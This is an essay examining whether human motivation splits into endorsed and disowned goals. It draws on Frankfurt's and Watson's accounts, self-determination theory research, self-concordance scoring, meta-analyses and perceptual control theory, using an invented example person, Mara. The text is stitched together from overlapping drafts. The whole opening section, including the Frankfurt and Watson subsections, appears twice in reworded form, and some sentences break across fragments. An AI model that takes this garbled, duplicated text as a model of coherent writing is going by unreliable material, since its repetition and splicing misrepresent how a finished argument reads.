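# Does Human Motivation Divide into Deep and Base Goals? The Evidence from Psychology and Neuroscience

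## What it means to say that people have deep and base goals

People often want things that they wish they did not want. A smoker craves a cigarette and would like the craving to go away. Someone who has promised to be patient feels an urge to shout. Philosophers since Plato have taken such conflicts to suggest that some of a person's motives belong to that person more fully than others. A deep goal, or endorsed goal, is a goal that a person approves of on reflection. A base goal, or disowned desire, is a desire that moves a person who on reflection would rather it did not. The division claim is that human motivation splits into these two classes and that endorsed goals have a special standing. Psychologists and neuroscientists have gathered relevant evidence, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what the claim means, and philosophers disagree about that.

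Mara, an invented example, scrolls on her phone most nights and says every time that she would rather read. Philosophers use "desire" in a wide sense, which *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) applies to virtually any motivational factor that could help explain an intentional action. In this sense, Mara has conflicting desires to scroll and to read, and she acts on the desire to scroll. She also has a second-order desire, meaning a desire about her own desires, if she wants her desire to scroll to weaken. Her remark about reading doesn't settle whether she wants this, because she may mean only that books are better.

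A goal is narrower than a desire. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005) describes a father who feels, out of nowhere, a desire to kill the son he loves. The desire is real, and firing a pistol would satisfy it. Yet Frankfurt denies that the father has even a weak reason to fire, because killing his son is not among his goals. In Frankfurt's view, a person who has a desire must decide whether to accept it and give its object some place, however low, among their priorities, or to disown it and give it no place at all. Frankfurt calls this acceptance "identifying" with the desire. Weary resignation is enough, so identifying with a desire is somewhat weaker than endorsing it in the ordinary sense.

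Strictly speaking, then, "base goal" is a misnomer, because a desire Mara has disowned is not one of her goals. She can also rank one desire below another without disowning it. If she thinks scrolling is a decent way to unwind but ranks it below reading, she accepts both desires. Spending her evenings scrolling would show weak self-control, but not a split between desires she accepts and desires she disowns.

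### Frankfurt's addicts

Frankfurt set out the modern version of the idea in a 1971 essay, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Course notes from Pomona College collect its definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves that person to act. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will. Frankfurt distinguishes this from other second-order desires with the example of a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving for a drug in order to understand it, but does not want the craving to lead to taking the drug.

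The essay's best-known examples are three drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but doesn't want the craving to move him. It moves him anyway, and he can say with some justice that it is "a force other than his own". The wanton addict may feel the same craving, and even a contrary desire to stay clean, but he has no preference about which desire moves him. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would not change it.

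All three addicts take the drug because they crave it, but they differ in their attitudes to the craving. For Frankfurt, that attitude determines whether the desire is the person's own, however strong the desire is. The willing addict could not stop if he tried, yet Frankfurt counts him as taking the drug of his own free will. An experimenter can therefore show that an urge is compulsive without showing that the person disowns it. On this account, Mara's scrolling is base only if she wants not to be moved by the urge to scroll.

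### Watson's alternative, and the regress

Gary Watson thought that Frankfurt had picked the wrong marker. He argued that people deciding what to do usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, not by choosing among their desires. At ten in the evening, Mara asks what would be a good way to spend the next hour, and her answer, if she has one, expresses what she values. Any wish about her own urges comes afterwards and rests on the same reasons.

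Watson takes a person's values to be the ends and principles that the person would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life. These values make up what Watson calls the valuational system, which combines with factual beliefs to yield judgements about what to do, all things considered. The motivational system is whatever moves the person to act. The two systems must overlap a good deal, because valuing something partly involves wanting it, but they need not match completely. For example, a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing any value in doing so.

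Valuing something differs from merely desiring it in where the want comes from and what role it plays, so we cannot tell them apart by what a person wants. For example, someone may want to eat because they are hungry, because they need the food, or because they like eating.

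## What it means to say that people have deep and base goals

People often want things that they wish they did not want. A smoker craves a cigarette and would like the craving to go away. Someone who has promised to be patient feels an urge to shout. Philosophers since Plato have taken such conflicts to suggest that some of a person's motives belong to that person more fully than others. A deep goal, or endorsed goal, is one that a person stands behind on reflection. A base goal, or disowned desire, is a desire that moves a person who on reflection would rather it did not. The division claim is that human motivation splits into these two classes and that endorsed goals have a special standing. Psychologists and neuroscientists have gathered relevant evidence, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what the claim means, and philosophers disagree about that.

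Mara, an invented example, scrolls on her phone most nights and says every time that she would rather read. She has a desire to scroll in the wide sense that philosophers give the word. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) uses it for virtually any motivational factor that could help explain an intentional action. She also has a desire to read. So far she has only two conflicting desires, and she acts on the desire to scroll. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, and Mara has one if she wants her desire to scroll to weaken. Her remark about reading does not settle whether she does, because she may mean only that books are better.

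A goal is narrower than a desire. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005) describes a father who suddenly feels a desire to kill the son he loves. Firing a pistol would satisfy the desire, but Frankfurt denies that the father has even a weak reason to fire, because killing his son is not among his goals. In Frankfurt's view, a person who has a desire must decide whether to accept it and give its object some place, however low, among their priorities, or to disown it and give it no place at all. A person can accept a desire with no more than weary resignation, so what Frankfurt calls "identifying" with a desire is somewhat weaker than endorsing it in the ordinary sense.

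If Mara has disowned a desire, it is not one of her goals, so "base goal" is, strictly speaking, a misnomer. She can also rank a desire low without disowning it. If she thinks scrolling is a decent way to unwind but values reading more, she accepts both desires. Spending her evenings scrolling instead of reading is then a sign of weak self-control, but not of a conflict between a desire she accepts and one she disowns.

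### Frankfurt's addicts

Frankfurt set out the modern version of the idea in a 1971 essay, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". According to course notes from Pomona College, the essay defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a person's will as whichever first-order desire actually moves that person to act. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will. A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving for the drug in order to understand it, but does not want the craving to lead to taking the drug.

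The essay's best-known examples are three drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to be moved by the craving. He acts on it anyway, and can say with some justification that it is "a force other than his own". The wanton addict may feel the same craving, and even a conflicting desire to stay clean, but he has no preference about which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition.

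All three addicts take the drug because they crave it, but they differ in their attitudes to the craving. For Frankfurt, a person's attitude to a desire, rather than its strength, determines whether the desire is their own. The willing addict would crave the drug whether he wanted to or not, yet Frankfurt counts him as taking it of his own free will. So an experimenter who shows that an urge is compulsive has not yet shown that the person disowns it. On this account, Mara's scrolling is base only if she wants not to be moved by her urge to scroll.

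### Watson's alternative, and the regress

Gary Watson thought Frankfurt had chosen the wrong way to tell deep goals from base ones. Watson argues that when people decide what to do, they usually start by asking which course of action is most worth taking, not by choosing among their desires. At ten in the evening, Mara asks what would be a good way to spend the next hour, and her answer expresses what she values. She forms any wishes about her own urges afterwards, for the same reasons.

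Watson takes a person's values to be the ends and principles that the person, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", would put forward as defining a good and defensible life. These values, together with factual beliefs, produce judgements about what to do, all things considered. Watson calls this the valuational system. The motivational system is whatever moves the person to act. The two must overlap a good deal, because valuing something partly means wanting it, but they can differ. For example, a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet while seeing no value in doing so.

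Valuing differs from merely desiring in the source of the want and its role among the person's other ends. Someone may want to eat out of hunger, for the nourishment or for the pleasure of it, so a list of the things Mara wants would not show which of her desires are deep and which are base. The respectable desire is not always the deep one. Watson describes people who are still averse to divorce because of their upbringing, even though they see no justification for staying married. If Mara's wish to read is leftover guilt from a bookish childhood, and she judges on a calm morning that an hour of silly videos does her good, then on Watson's account the scrolling expresses her values and her wish to read does not.

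Watson objects to Frankfurt that second-order volitions are themselves just desires. Suppose Mara wants to scroll, wants to read, and wants her desire to read to win. That third desire may simply compete with the other two, so Frankfurt needs to explain why it should decide between them. If it needs the backing of a still higher desire, that one needs backing too, and so on without end. Frankfurt had seen this difficulty in 1971 and answered that a person can stop the series by identifying "decisively" with a first-order desire, which leaves no further question to ask. Watson called this arbitrary if it only means refusing to go higher. If decisive commitment is some other kind of act, Mara could commit herself directly to reading, and the higher-order desires would be unnecessary.

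Frankfurt tried twice more to stop the regress, and Peeters (2016) discusses both attempts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. In 1987 Frankfurt compared the problem to checking a sum. One can always add the column again, but someone who has found no conflict between the results, and expects none, has a reason to stop. In 1992 he dropped the requirement of a decision. A person now identifies with a desire by being satisfied with it, and satisfaction is "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition", where "its" refers to the person's whole mind. Peeters grants that this stops the regress, since satisfaction requires no further attitude. But the philosopher David Velleman objects that a depressed person may also lack any inclination to change, and it would be odd to treat that as a mark of what the person really wants. Mara, for example, might stop minding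 about her phone because she has made peace with it or because she has given up.

Watson's account faces the same problem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund point out that people can step back from their value judgements just as they can from their desires. The accompanying *Notes to Personal Autonomy* gives Frankfurt's counterexample of a mother who concludes that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, finds that she cannot do it, and is glad that she cannot, so she does not side with her own judgement. Whichever attitude a theorist picks as the person's own, someone can ask what makes that attitude special.

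Sayre-McCord and Smith propose in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own* that a desire is a person's own if it is robust, meaning that it persists through experience, new information and reflection, whether or not the person approves of it. An alcoholic's desire to drink can be a central part of who she is even if she sincerely wishes it did not move her. By this measure, Mara's desire to scroll, which she has acted on every night for a decade, is as much her own as her love of novels.

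No argument so far has shown that one of these markers is the right one. This matters for the evidence because a researcher has to choose what to ask Mara. She could truthfully say that reading is better, that she is quite content to scroll, and that she has been scrolling for years.

### Three kinds of hierarchy

Writers on motivation use "hierarchy" for at least three different orderings, and readers can easily mistake a finding about one for a finding about another.

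Frankfurt and Watson rank the goals a person endorses above the person's urges. A goal ranks higher because of the person's attitude to it, or because it comes from the person's values.

Goals can be ordered by purpose, with ends above means. Mara charges her reading lamp in order to read, and reads in order to understand the world a little better. Frankfurt argues that people need some final ends, things they want for their own sake, because a life of only intermediate steps would give no sense of achievement. This ordering is different from ranking endorsed goals above urges, because people can disown something they want for its own sake. The unwilling addict, for example, may want the drug for its own sake but disown that desire. Finding a dealer is then a means to something he does not stand behind.

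Goals can be ordered by which needs are urgent and which can wait. In 1943, the psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed that hunger and the need for safety dominate a person's motivation until they are largely satisfied, after which needs such as esteem become more prominent. In this ordering, the "lower" needs are the ones that come first. A hungry person usually endorses the desire to eat without hesitation.

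An extrapolation model is a procedure that uses what people want now to infer what they would want under better conditions, such as more knowledge or more reflection. The best-known example is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for what an advanced AI should aim at. Such a model might rely on ranking the wants people endorse above their urges, because it must include some way to select which present wants to carry forward, and Mara's own view of her scrolling looks like a better guide than the hours she spends on it.

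### Five claims inside the division claim

The existence of deep goals is also disputed outside the theory of free will. Critics of nudging, the practice of steering people's choices by changing how options are presented, have denied that "true preferences" exist or that outsiders could reliably know them. *What I Really, Really Want* (2025) replies to these critics and defends the view that some existing preferences have a special status. Evidence cannot fully settle this dispute, because whether a preference has special status is partly an ethical question. But evidence can bear on five narrower claims, any of which could be false even if others are true.

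1. People can tell the two classes apart. It would count in favour if several methods, such as asking Mara what she values, asking how she feels about the urge, and recording what she regrets the next morning, sorted her desires into the same two groups with few left in between. It would count against if the sorting changed with the wording of the question, or if desires spread evenly along a scale from fully accepted to fully rejected. Watson conceded that desires in which a person sees no value at all are perhaps rare.

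2. The two classes have different causes. Evidence for this would be an injury, drug or bodily state that changes urges and leaves endorsed goals alone, ideally alongside another that does the reverse. Evidence against would be a single process that produces both Mara's urge to scroll and her considered view of it. Watson has more at stake here than Frankfurt, because Watson's account needs independent sources of motivation, whereas Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts can have exactly the same craving.

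3. Endorsement guides behaviour. If it does, people should act less often on a desire they disown than on an equally strong one they accept, or should take steps against it, as Mara would by leaving the phone in the kitchen. The claim is in trouble if endorsement predicts nothing once researchers know how strong the desire is, or if people mostly come to endorse whatever they already do.

4. Endorsement is stable under reflection. Mara should give the same verdict in the morning and at midnight, and keep it after learning more and hearing the other side. Verdicts that follow her mood, or the order in which she hears the arguments, would count against. Watson saw the danger: a desire can temporarily colour a person's judgement of its object, so that for as long as it lasts the thing seems worth having. Stability is not enough by itself, though. An addiction can be stable too, so the comparison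 that matters is between attitudes to the desire, and not just between desires.

5. What counts as deep does not depend on who is judging. In favour would be observers with opposed moral views who pick out the same desires as Mara's deep ones, and agree with Mara. Against would be observers who each pick the desires they happen to approve of, a possibility that psychologists have tested in experiments on second-order desires and the true self. Some disagreement may be innocent, because "is this desire really hers?" can be two questions. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, separates asking what a person may fairly take credit or blame for from asking what makes the person who he or she is. Observers who answer different questions have not yet disagreed about Mara.

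## The view that endorsed goals are a higher level of motivation

Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began developing in the 1970s, probably supplies the strongest empirical case for dividing motivation into deep and base goals. Psychologists who work with the theory ask why a person pursues each goal. If Mara reads because novels interest her, or because she thinks reading matters, they call her motive autonomous. If she reads because her book group will tease her otherwise, or because she feels guilty when she skips a night, they call it controlled. Autonomous motives are the theory's nearest equivalent to endorsed goals, and Deci and Ryan argue that people who act on them persist longer and are happier.

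Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues (2022), in *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True*, trace the distinction to the psychologist Richard de Charms, who contrasted feeling like the "origin" of one's actions with feeling like a "pawn". A pawn resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, but usually acts because of a reward, a threat or another person's expectations rather than a craving. This limits how much we can learn about urges from the theory.

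### Five kinds of reason

Deci and Ryan first studied intrinsic motivation, which means doing something for its own sake. They later divided all other motives, called extrinsic, into four kinds, according to how far a person has made the reason their own. Ryan calls it internalization when people take in rules that are "originally alien or external to the self". A child may tidy up at first to avoid a scolding, later to avoid feeling guilty, and eventually because she thinks people who share a room should keep it tidy.

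The table lists motives from least to most autonomous. *Testing a Continuum Structure of Self-Determined Motivation* (Howard, Gagné and Bureau, 2017) quotes all the sample items, which come from questionnaires about exercise and sport.

| Motive | Why the person acts | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| External | To gain a reward from others or avoid a punishment | "I exercise because other people say I should" |
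| Introjected | To avoid guilt or shame, or to feel proud | "I feel ashamed when I miss an exercise session" |
| Identified | Because the activity seems important | "I value the benefits of exercise" |
| Integrated | Because the activity expresses who the person is | "Because it's an opportunity to just be who I am" |
| Intrinsic | Out of interest or enjoyment | "I find exercise a pleasurable activity" |

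Researchers usually count external and introjected motives as controlled and the other three as autonomous. Many questionnaires also cover amotivation, which means seeing no reason to act ("I wonder what is the point").

Introjected motives are the hard case for the division claim because they come from inside the person, who may sincerely approve of the goal but still feels them as pressure. Watson's people who are averse to divorce only because of their upbringing would fit here, as would the tennis player Andre Agassi. *Goal Motives, Approach/Avoidance Appraisals, Psychological Needs, and Well-Being* (Sezer, Riddell and colleagues, 2024) starts by quoting Agassi's autobiography, where he wrote of his demanding father that "his voice doesn't just feel like my own, it is my own". Sezer and colleagues treat this as describing a goal that was never really personal, and they point out that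 Agassi felt empty when he became world number one. The quote could also be read as a report that the motive had become his.

Autonomy in this sense is different from independence. A patient who willingly leaves a decision to her doctor is acting autonomously. According to Howard, Gagné and Morin (2020), in *Putting the Pieces Together*, people can move from any kind of motive to any other, rather than in a fixed order, and they usually have several at once. An endorsed motive is "higher" only in the sense that the person has made it more fully their own.

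Internalization also complicates the idea that deep and base goals have different causes. Mara's love of novels may have begun because a parent praised her for reading. If so, an outside reward started it, and later events made it her own. A theory in which one kind of motive can turn into the other gives little support to Watson's claim that the two have independent sources.

Autonomous motives and endorsed goals match poorly at the top of the scale. Suppose Mara enjoys scrolling and says so. Enjoyment counts as intrinsic motivation, so her reason for scrolling would be maximally autonomous, even if she wishes the urge would go away. Integrated motives come closest to what Frankfurt and Watson had in mind, since Ryan and colleagues describe them as fully self-endorsed and consistent with the person's other values.

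### Turning reasons into a score

Kennon Sheldon, a psychologist who worked with Deci and Ryan in the early 1990s, was the first to apply their scheme to goals that people write down for themselves. In *Optimizing free will* (Sheldon, 2025), he recalls his surprise that many people reported pursuing life goals they neither wanted nor liked. He and Andrew Elliot then built a model around self-concordance, the extent to which a person pursues goals from autonomous rather than controlled motives.

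To compute a self-concordance score, a researcher asks the person to rate several reasons for pursuing a goal, combines the autonomous ratings, combines the controlled ratings, and subtracts the second figure from the first. Suppose Mara lists two goals, reading a novel every month and finishing an accountancy course, and rates four reasons for each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Averaging the ratings in each pair gives these scores:

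| Goal | Intrinsic | Identified | Introjected | External | Autonomous average | Controlled average | Self-concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novel a month | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Accountancy course | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3.5 | 6.0 | −2.5 |

Mara gives both goals a 5 for importance, so she values them equally. The course scores lower because she doesn't enjoy it and feels pushed into it. The subtraction is based on the assumption that pressure cancels endorsement, which is debatable because Mara might well take the course even if nobody were pushing her.

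An older formula, the relative autonomy index, adds twice the intrinsic rating to the identified rating, then subtracts the introjected rating and twice the external rating. Mara's reading scores 12 + 5 − 4 − 2 = 11, and her course scores 4 + 5 − 6 − 12 = −9. Ünlü (2016), in *Adjusting Potentially Confounded Scoring Protocols for Motivation Aggregation in Organismic Integration Theory*, objects that identified and introjected motives are each partly internal and partly external, so each should count partly on both sides. Ünlü proposes estimating the shares from data by treating each of these two motives as a weighted mixture of intrinsic and external motivation. If introjected motives turned out to be, say, 40 per cent internal, 40 per cent of Mara's guilt rating for reading would count towards autonomy.

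Neither formula covers temptation. Mara would not list "scroll more" among her goals, so a study that begins with such a list leaves out the desire she is most likely to disown. The goals at the low end of the scale are ones people adopted under pressure. Evidence about those goals is relevant to the division claim, but it is not evidence about cravings.

### A gradient with no gap in the middle

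In 2017, Howard and colleagues tested whether people's motives divide into autonomous and controlled ones. They used a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. It covered 486 samples with more than 205,000 people, who had filled in one of 13 questionnaires about areas of life such as work, education and sport. They calculated the correlation between each pair of motives and corrected it for measurement error. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the two motives are unrelated.

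| | External | Introjected | Identified | Integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introjected | .56 | | | |
| Identified | .17 | .60 | | |
| Integrated | .13 | .52 | .91 | |
| Intrinsic | −.09 | .31 | .85 | .82 |

Deci and Ryan's ordering predicts that neighbouring motives will correlate more strongly than distant ones, and they mostly do. In the first column, the correlation with external motives falls at every step. The one small exception to the prediction is that intrinsic motives are slightly closer to identified than to integrated ones. Howard and colleagues also used multidimensional scaling, which maps the motives so that closely related ones lie near each other. Placing the motives along a single line reproduced more than 99 per cent of the pattern. Their order was much the same across areas of life and countries, but the distances between them varied a good deal from sample to sample,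 for reasons the researchers could not identify.

This is good evidence for the ordering but also evidence against a two-way split. Introjected motives correlate with identified motives at .60, at least as strongly as they do with external motives (.56, or .60 in a second calculation). If motives formed two classes, divided where researchers usually draw the boundary, introjected motives would belong with external ones and correlate only weakly with identified ones. People who exercise out of guilt are about as likely to say that they value exercise as to say that others are pushing them. Howard and colleagues advise against merging the motives into an autonomous and a controlled group, because introjection seems to be "a mix of self-determination and control".

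The gradient is uneven, though, because identified, integrated and intrinsic motives correlate with one another at .82 to .91. A defender of the division claim could treat these three as a real class of endorsed motives and only the rest as graded, but that class would include things people merely enjoy, and Mara may enjoy scrolling. The high correlations also make integrated motives, the best candidates for deep goals, almost impossible to measure separately. Howard and colleagues suggest either dropping them from the theory or finding a new way to define and measure them.

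Correlations cannot rule out a hidden split, because two groups of people can produce the same correlations as a smooth spread. Profile studies, which look for groups of people who report similar combinations of motives, come closer to testing for a split. If the gradient is real, most groups should have one dominant motive, with the others weaker the further they lie from it. Howard and colleagues report in a 2020 review that most profile studies found this pattern. Some found groups that did not fit it, but many of those groups were very small. In a study of 3,220 students in physical education, the profiles followed the gradient more closely when the researchers kept four motives separate than when they merged them into autonomous and controlled motivation.

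Even these studies sort people, while the claim that motivation divides in two is about the goals within one person. A direct test would have each participant rate dozens of goals and urges, then check whether that person's ratings cluster at the two ends of the scale. Anyone who builds an extrapolation model on endorsed goals will probably need a cut-off or a set of weights, and the questionnaires give no obvious place to put the cut-off.

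### One line or several

A single line may also be too simple. In *Evidence Against the Continuum Structure Underlying Motivation Measures Derived From Self-Determination Theory*, Chemolli and Gagné (2014) applied a stricter test, Rasch analysis, to two questionnaires, one about work and one about study. The method places questions and people on the same line. In a mathematics test, for example, pupils who can solve equations can nearly always add. If the test measures only one thing, a pupil's position on the line should predict their answers apart from random noise. Any pattern in what the position fails to predict means that the test measures more than one thing.

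Chemolli and Gagné found no support for a single continuum in either questionnaire. The questions fitted a continuum reasonably well, but many participants' answers did not. On the work questionnaire, about 22 per cent of participants gave answers more erratic than the model allows, and another 30 per cent gave suspiciously regular answers. On the study questionnaire, about 15 per cent were too erratic. A position on the continuum is a poor summary of these people's motives.

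How much this matters depends on what the continuum is supposed to be. Mara can read for pleasure and out of guilt on the same evening, so motives are unlike stages of learning, in which a pupil must understand multiplication before mastering calculus. The 2020 review by Howard and colleagues points out that Deci and Ryan put motives in an order but never required each person to have only one of them at a time.

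Sheldon, Osin and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the Dimensionality of the Relative Autonomy Continuum*, responded to such doubts by gathering all the questionnaire items they could find and testing the continuum on American and Russian samples. The version published in 2017 had 1,547 participants in four samples, and a single dimension explained 38 to 71 per cent of the variation. A map with two dimensions fitted equally well and arranged the motives in a semicircle. Sheldon's team suggested that the second dimension might be effort or self-control, which would be highest for introjected motives and low for both intrinsic motivation and amotivation. If they are right, motives differ partly in how hard people have to push themselves, which is separate from whether they endorse the goal.

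Bifactor models offer a compromise by splitting each answer into a part shared with all the other answers and a part shared only with answers about the same kind of motive. Howard and other colleagues fitted such a model to the answers of 1,124 Canadian employees. The shared part looked like a scale of self-determination. Intrinsic and identified motives were strongly positive on it, introjected motives moderately positive, external motives close to zero, and amotivation strongly negative. The separate parts still helped to predict outcomes such as commitment to the employer, so motives seemed to differ both in degree and in kind. Another team found the same pattern in two samples of university students. In an earlier study of 186 students, the shared factor instead reflected how motivated people were overall.

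The result for external motives fits poorly with the self-concordance score, which subtracts them as though pressure were the opposite of endorsement. Among the Canadian employees, the opposite of endorsement was seeing no point in the work, and external motives were roughly neutral. Someone can care about nursing and also need the salary. Introjected motives, which the formula also subtracts, were on the positive side.

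### Effort, progress and well-being

Even if endorsement is a matter of degree, it could still be special, because goals that people endorse more might go better for them. In Sheldon and Elliot's model, people put more effort into self-concordant goals and so make more progress. Progress helps to satisfy the psychological needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others, and satisfying these needs improves well-being.

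Sezer and colleagues tested this sequence by pooling 978 effect sizes from 77 studies. Self-concordance correlated at .29 with effort and related attitudes such as commitment, .26 with progress, .46 with need satisfaction and .39 with well-being. All four exceed the average effect in psychology, which Ryan and colleagues put at about .21.

The detailed results support the model less well. When Sezer and colleagues fitted the whole sequence at once, the path from self-concordance to well-being through effort, progress and need satisfaction had a strength of only .09. A shorter path goes from self-concordance directly to need satisfaction (.46) and then to well-being (.70), and multiplying these two links gives a strength of about .32. So most of the link with well-being bypasses effort and progress. However, one of the three needs is autonomy, the feeling of acting willingly, and the self-concordance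 score already measures something very similar. The shorter path may therefore partly reflect people reporting the same feeling twice. Ryan and colleagues themselves warn that overlapping content and shared measurement methods can affect the size of such correlations.

Sezer and colleagues then repeated the analysis, treating autonomous and controlled motives separately. Across 76 estimates, the correlation between the two was below .01. On average, then, how much a person values or enjoys a goal is almost unrelated to how much pressure they feel to pursue it.

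| | Autonomous motives | Controlled motives |
|---|---|---|
| Effort, commitment and similar | .38 | below .01 |
| Ambivalence, giving up and similar | −.15 | .21 |
| Progress | .28 | −.02 |
| Need satisfaction | .32 | −.22 |
| Well-being | .32 | −.12 |
| Ill-being | −.10 | .28 |

In the 2017 meta-analysis, introjected motives correlated positively with identified ones, which suggests that autonomous and controlled motives should also correlate positively. That study pooled ratings of whole areas of life, while Sezer and colleagues pooled ratings of particular goals, which may explain some of the difference between their results. Neither study shows the strong negative correlation one would expect if goals were either endorsed or pressured, but seldom both.

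Controlled motives seem to do little harm to effort or progress, but they are associated with unhappiness and second thoughts about the goal. This is a problem for any single score, because Mara could score low either by caring little about a goal or by caring a lot under heavy pressure, and the two cases have different consequences.

The correlation of .38 between autonomous motives and effort is the best support here for the claim that endorsement guides behaviour, but it is not enough to establish it. People who enjoy a goal and think it important presumably also want it more, and these figures do not come from comparing endorsed and unendorsed desires of equal strength.

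Sheldon and Elliot's most distinctive prediction is also their least well supported. They expected that reaching a goal would improve well-being mainly when the goal was self-concordant. This comes close to saying that reaching a goal matters only if the person endorses it, and Sheldon still describes the benefit of reaching other goals as small or absent. Sezer and colleagues found only a handful of tests and could not pool the results. Sheldon and Elliot's 1999 studies supported the prediction. Bahrami and Cranney found the effect in 2017, but their model fitted better without it. Werner and Milyavskaya followed people's goals for a week and found no such effect, and an unpublished study found the reverse.

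Nearly all of this evidence consists of correlations between self-reports, and Sezer and colleagues say they cannot infer causes from it. A cheerful person may give more flattering reasons for what they are doing, and someone may come to value a goal because they are making progress on it. Of the 34 studies behind the main model, 19 measured everything at a single time. Results also varied widely. The researchers estimated that the link between self-concordance and effort in a new study would likely have a true value between −.08 and .77.

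Some better evidence comes from experiments on rewards. Experimenters give people an interesting activity, promise some of them a reward, then record how long each person continues during a free period with no reward. This measures behaviour, so it doesn't depend on how people describe their motives. In 1999 Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled the experiments and found that people who had expected a tangible reward spent less free time on the activity afterwards (a correlation of −.18). Unexpected rewards made no difference, and praise increased the time people spent (.16).

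Behaviourists disputed this. In 1996 Eisenberger and Cameron published a meta-analysis and called the harmful effect of rewards a myth. Deci and his co-authors reanalysed the same data and reported omissions, misclassified conditions and numerical errors. According to Ryan and colleagues, who are not neutral in this dispute, Eisenberger's side continued to reject the theory but did not contest the errors. If the reanalysis is right, giving people an outside reason to do something can change what they later do freely. But the experiments are about enjoyment, so they don't show that a value a person has thought about and endorsed works differently from an urge.

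### Approval or origin

Deci and Ryan claim to measure where a motive comes from, but a sceptic can reply that their questionnaires only measure how much people approve of a goal. Someone who agrees with "I value the benefits of exercise" may approve of exercise because it suits them, or because everyone they know admires runners. On this reading, a high self-concordance score means that a person likes the goal and feels little discomfort about it, so it is unsurprising that people with high scores are happier.

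Approval alone does not produce a high score, which answers the crudest version of the objection. Mara rated her accountancy course and her reading as equally important, but their scores were still far apart. Anyone who thinks a goal excellent but pursues it mostly out of shame will score low. A subtler version of the objection remains, because people also have to report whether they feel pushed, and they may be wrong about what is pushing them.

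Sheldon goes further and treats the score as a sign of how well a goal fits the person's deeper interests and values. He argues that people often don't know what they want but can usually tell how they feel about the goals they think they want. Whether they can tell in advance which goals will suit them is a separate question. He cites experiments in which people randomly assigned goals that did not suit their measured personalities had lower self-concordance scores. Because the assignment was random, the mismatch must have caused the difference, so the score reflects more than a general tendency to give cheerful answers.

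That is better evidence than another correlation, but it doesn't rule out approval as an explanation. People probably approve more of goals that suit them, so poor fit might lower the score by lowering approval. A good fit with someone's personality also doesn't show that the goal came from inside them, since a parent or an employer can pick a goal that suits a person well. To separate fit from approval, an experimenter could assign goals that suit people equally well and vary only how warmly the people around them approve. If warmer approval raised the scores, social approval would be one source of what the questionnaires count as autonomy.

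## The view that goals are ranked only as ends and means

Deci and Ryan rank a person's goals by how fully the person has made them their own. Other psychologists rank goals only by purpose, with ends above means, and their hierarchies have no layer of desires that the person disowns. If these hierarchies describe motivation completely, the claim that it divides into deep and base goals is wrong, and people's "deep" goals may just be the ones they give as their final reasons.

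### How one goal sets another

The most detailed account of such a hierarchy comes from control theory, which William Powers began applying to behaviour around 1960. *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) starts with the example of a thermostat, which senses the temperature, compares it with a setting, and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. The heating raises the sensed temperature until it matches the setting. In a person, the setting is a goal, which control theorists call a reference. The person compares the goal with what they perceive and acts to reduce the difference.

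Once such a loop settles down, the perceived state *p* depends on the reference *r* and on *d*, the effect that outside disturbances would have if the person did nothing about them:

*p* = *r* × G/(1 + G) + *d*/(1 + G)

G is the loop gain, which measures how strongly a person's response to a gap reduces that gap. Suppose Mara aims to read 30 pages a night, and noisy neighbours would cost her 10 pages if she put up with them. With a gain of 9, she reads 27 − 1 = 26 pages. With a gain of 99, she reads 29.6. A person with a high gain changes what they do and so gets nearly the same result despite such disruptions.

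This makes it risky to infer goals from actions. In one of Powers and colleagues' computer exercises, people use a mouse to trace a red rectangle with a white dot. The program transforms the mouse's movements so that people's hands move in a near-perfect circle without their noticing. An observer who saw only the hand would infer the wrong goal.

Powers's account of the hierarchy begins with a puzzle about spinal reflexes. These reflexes resist anything that shifts a limb, so they should also resist the brain's attempts to move it. Powers and colleagues answer that the brain changes the reflex's reference, and the reflex then brings the limb to its new position. They think that higher goals work the same way at every level, each setting references for the goals below it. In an example from *The Take Control Course*, someone who wants to be successful sets a goal of meeting deadlines, and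 therefore a goal of staying late to finish a project.

Charles Carver and Michael Scheier built a similar hierarchy. In "Goals and Behavior", a chapter of their book *On the Self-Regulation of Behavior* (1998), they treat "reference value" and "goal" as interchangeable for most purposes. *How Focusing on Superordinate Goals Motivates Broad, Long-Term Goal Pursuit* (Höchli, Brügger and Messner, 2018) uses a three-level version, in which "do 40 push-ups on Wednesday afternoon" serves "be in good physical shape", which serves "be healthy".

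The evidence is much stronger for the bottom of the hierarchy than for the top. When Powers and colleagues fitted their model to one person's attempt to follow a moving target for a minute, the model's error was only 3.6 per cent of the target's range. They are more tentative about the highest levels, which cover principles and "system concepts" such as the self.

A control theorist can describe Mara's evenings as two control loops, one for reading and one for scrolling, competing for the same hour, without mentioning disowned desires. Scholer and Higgins's *Conflict and control at different levels of self-regulation* distinguishes horizontal conflicts, between two goals at the same level, from vertical ones, between a higher concern and a lower one. It suggests that people can represent the same conflict in either way. Mara could think of herself as torn between two pastimes, or between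 being a well-read person and picking up her phone. If she can choose either description, the "lowness" of scrolling may come from how she describes it.

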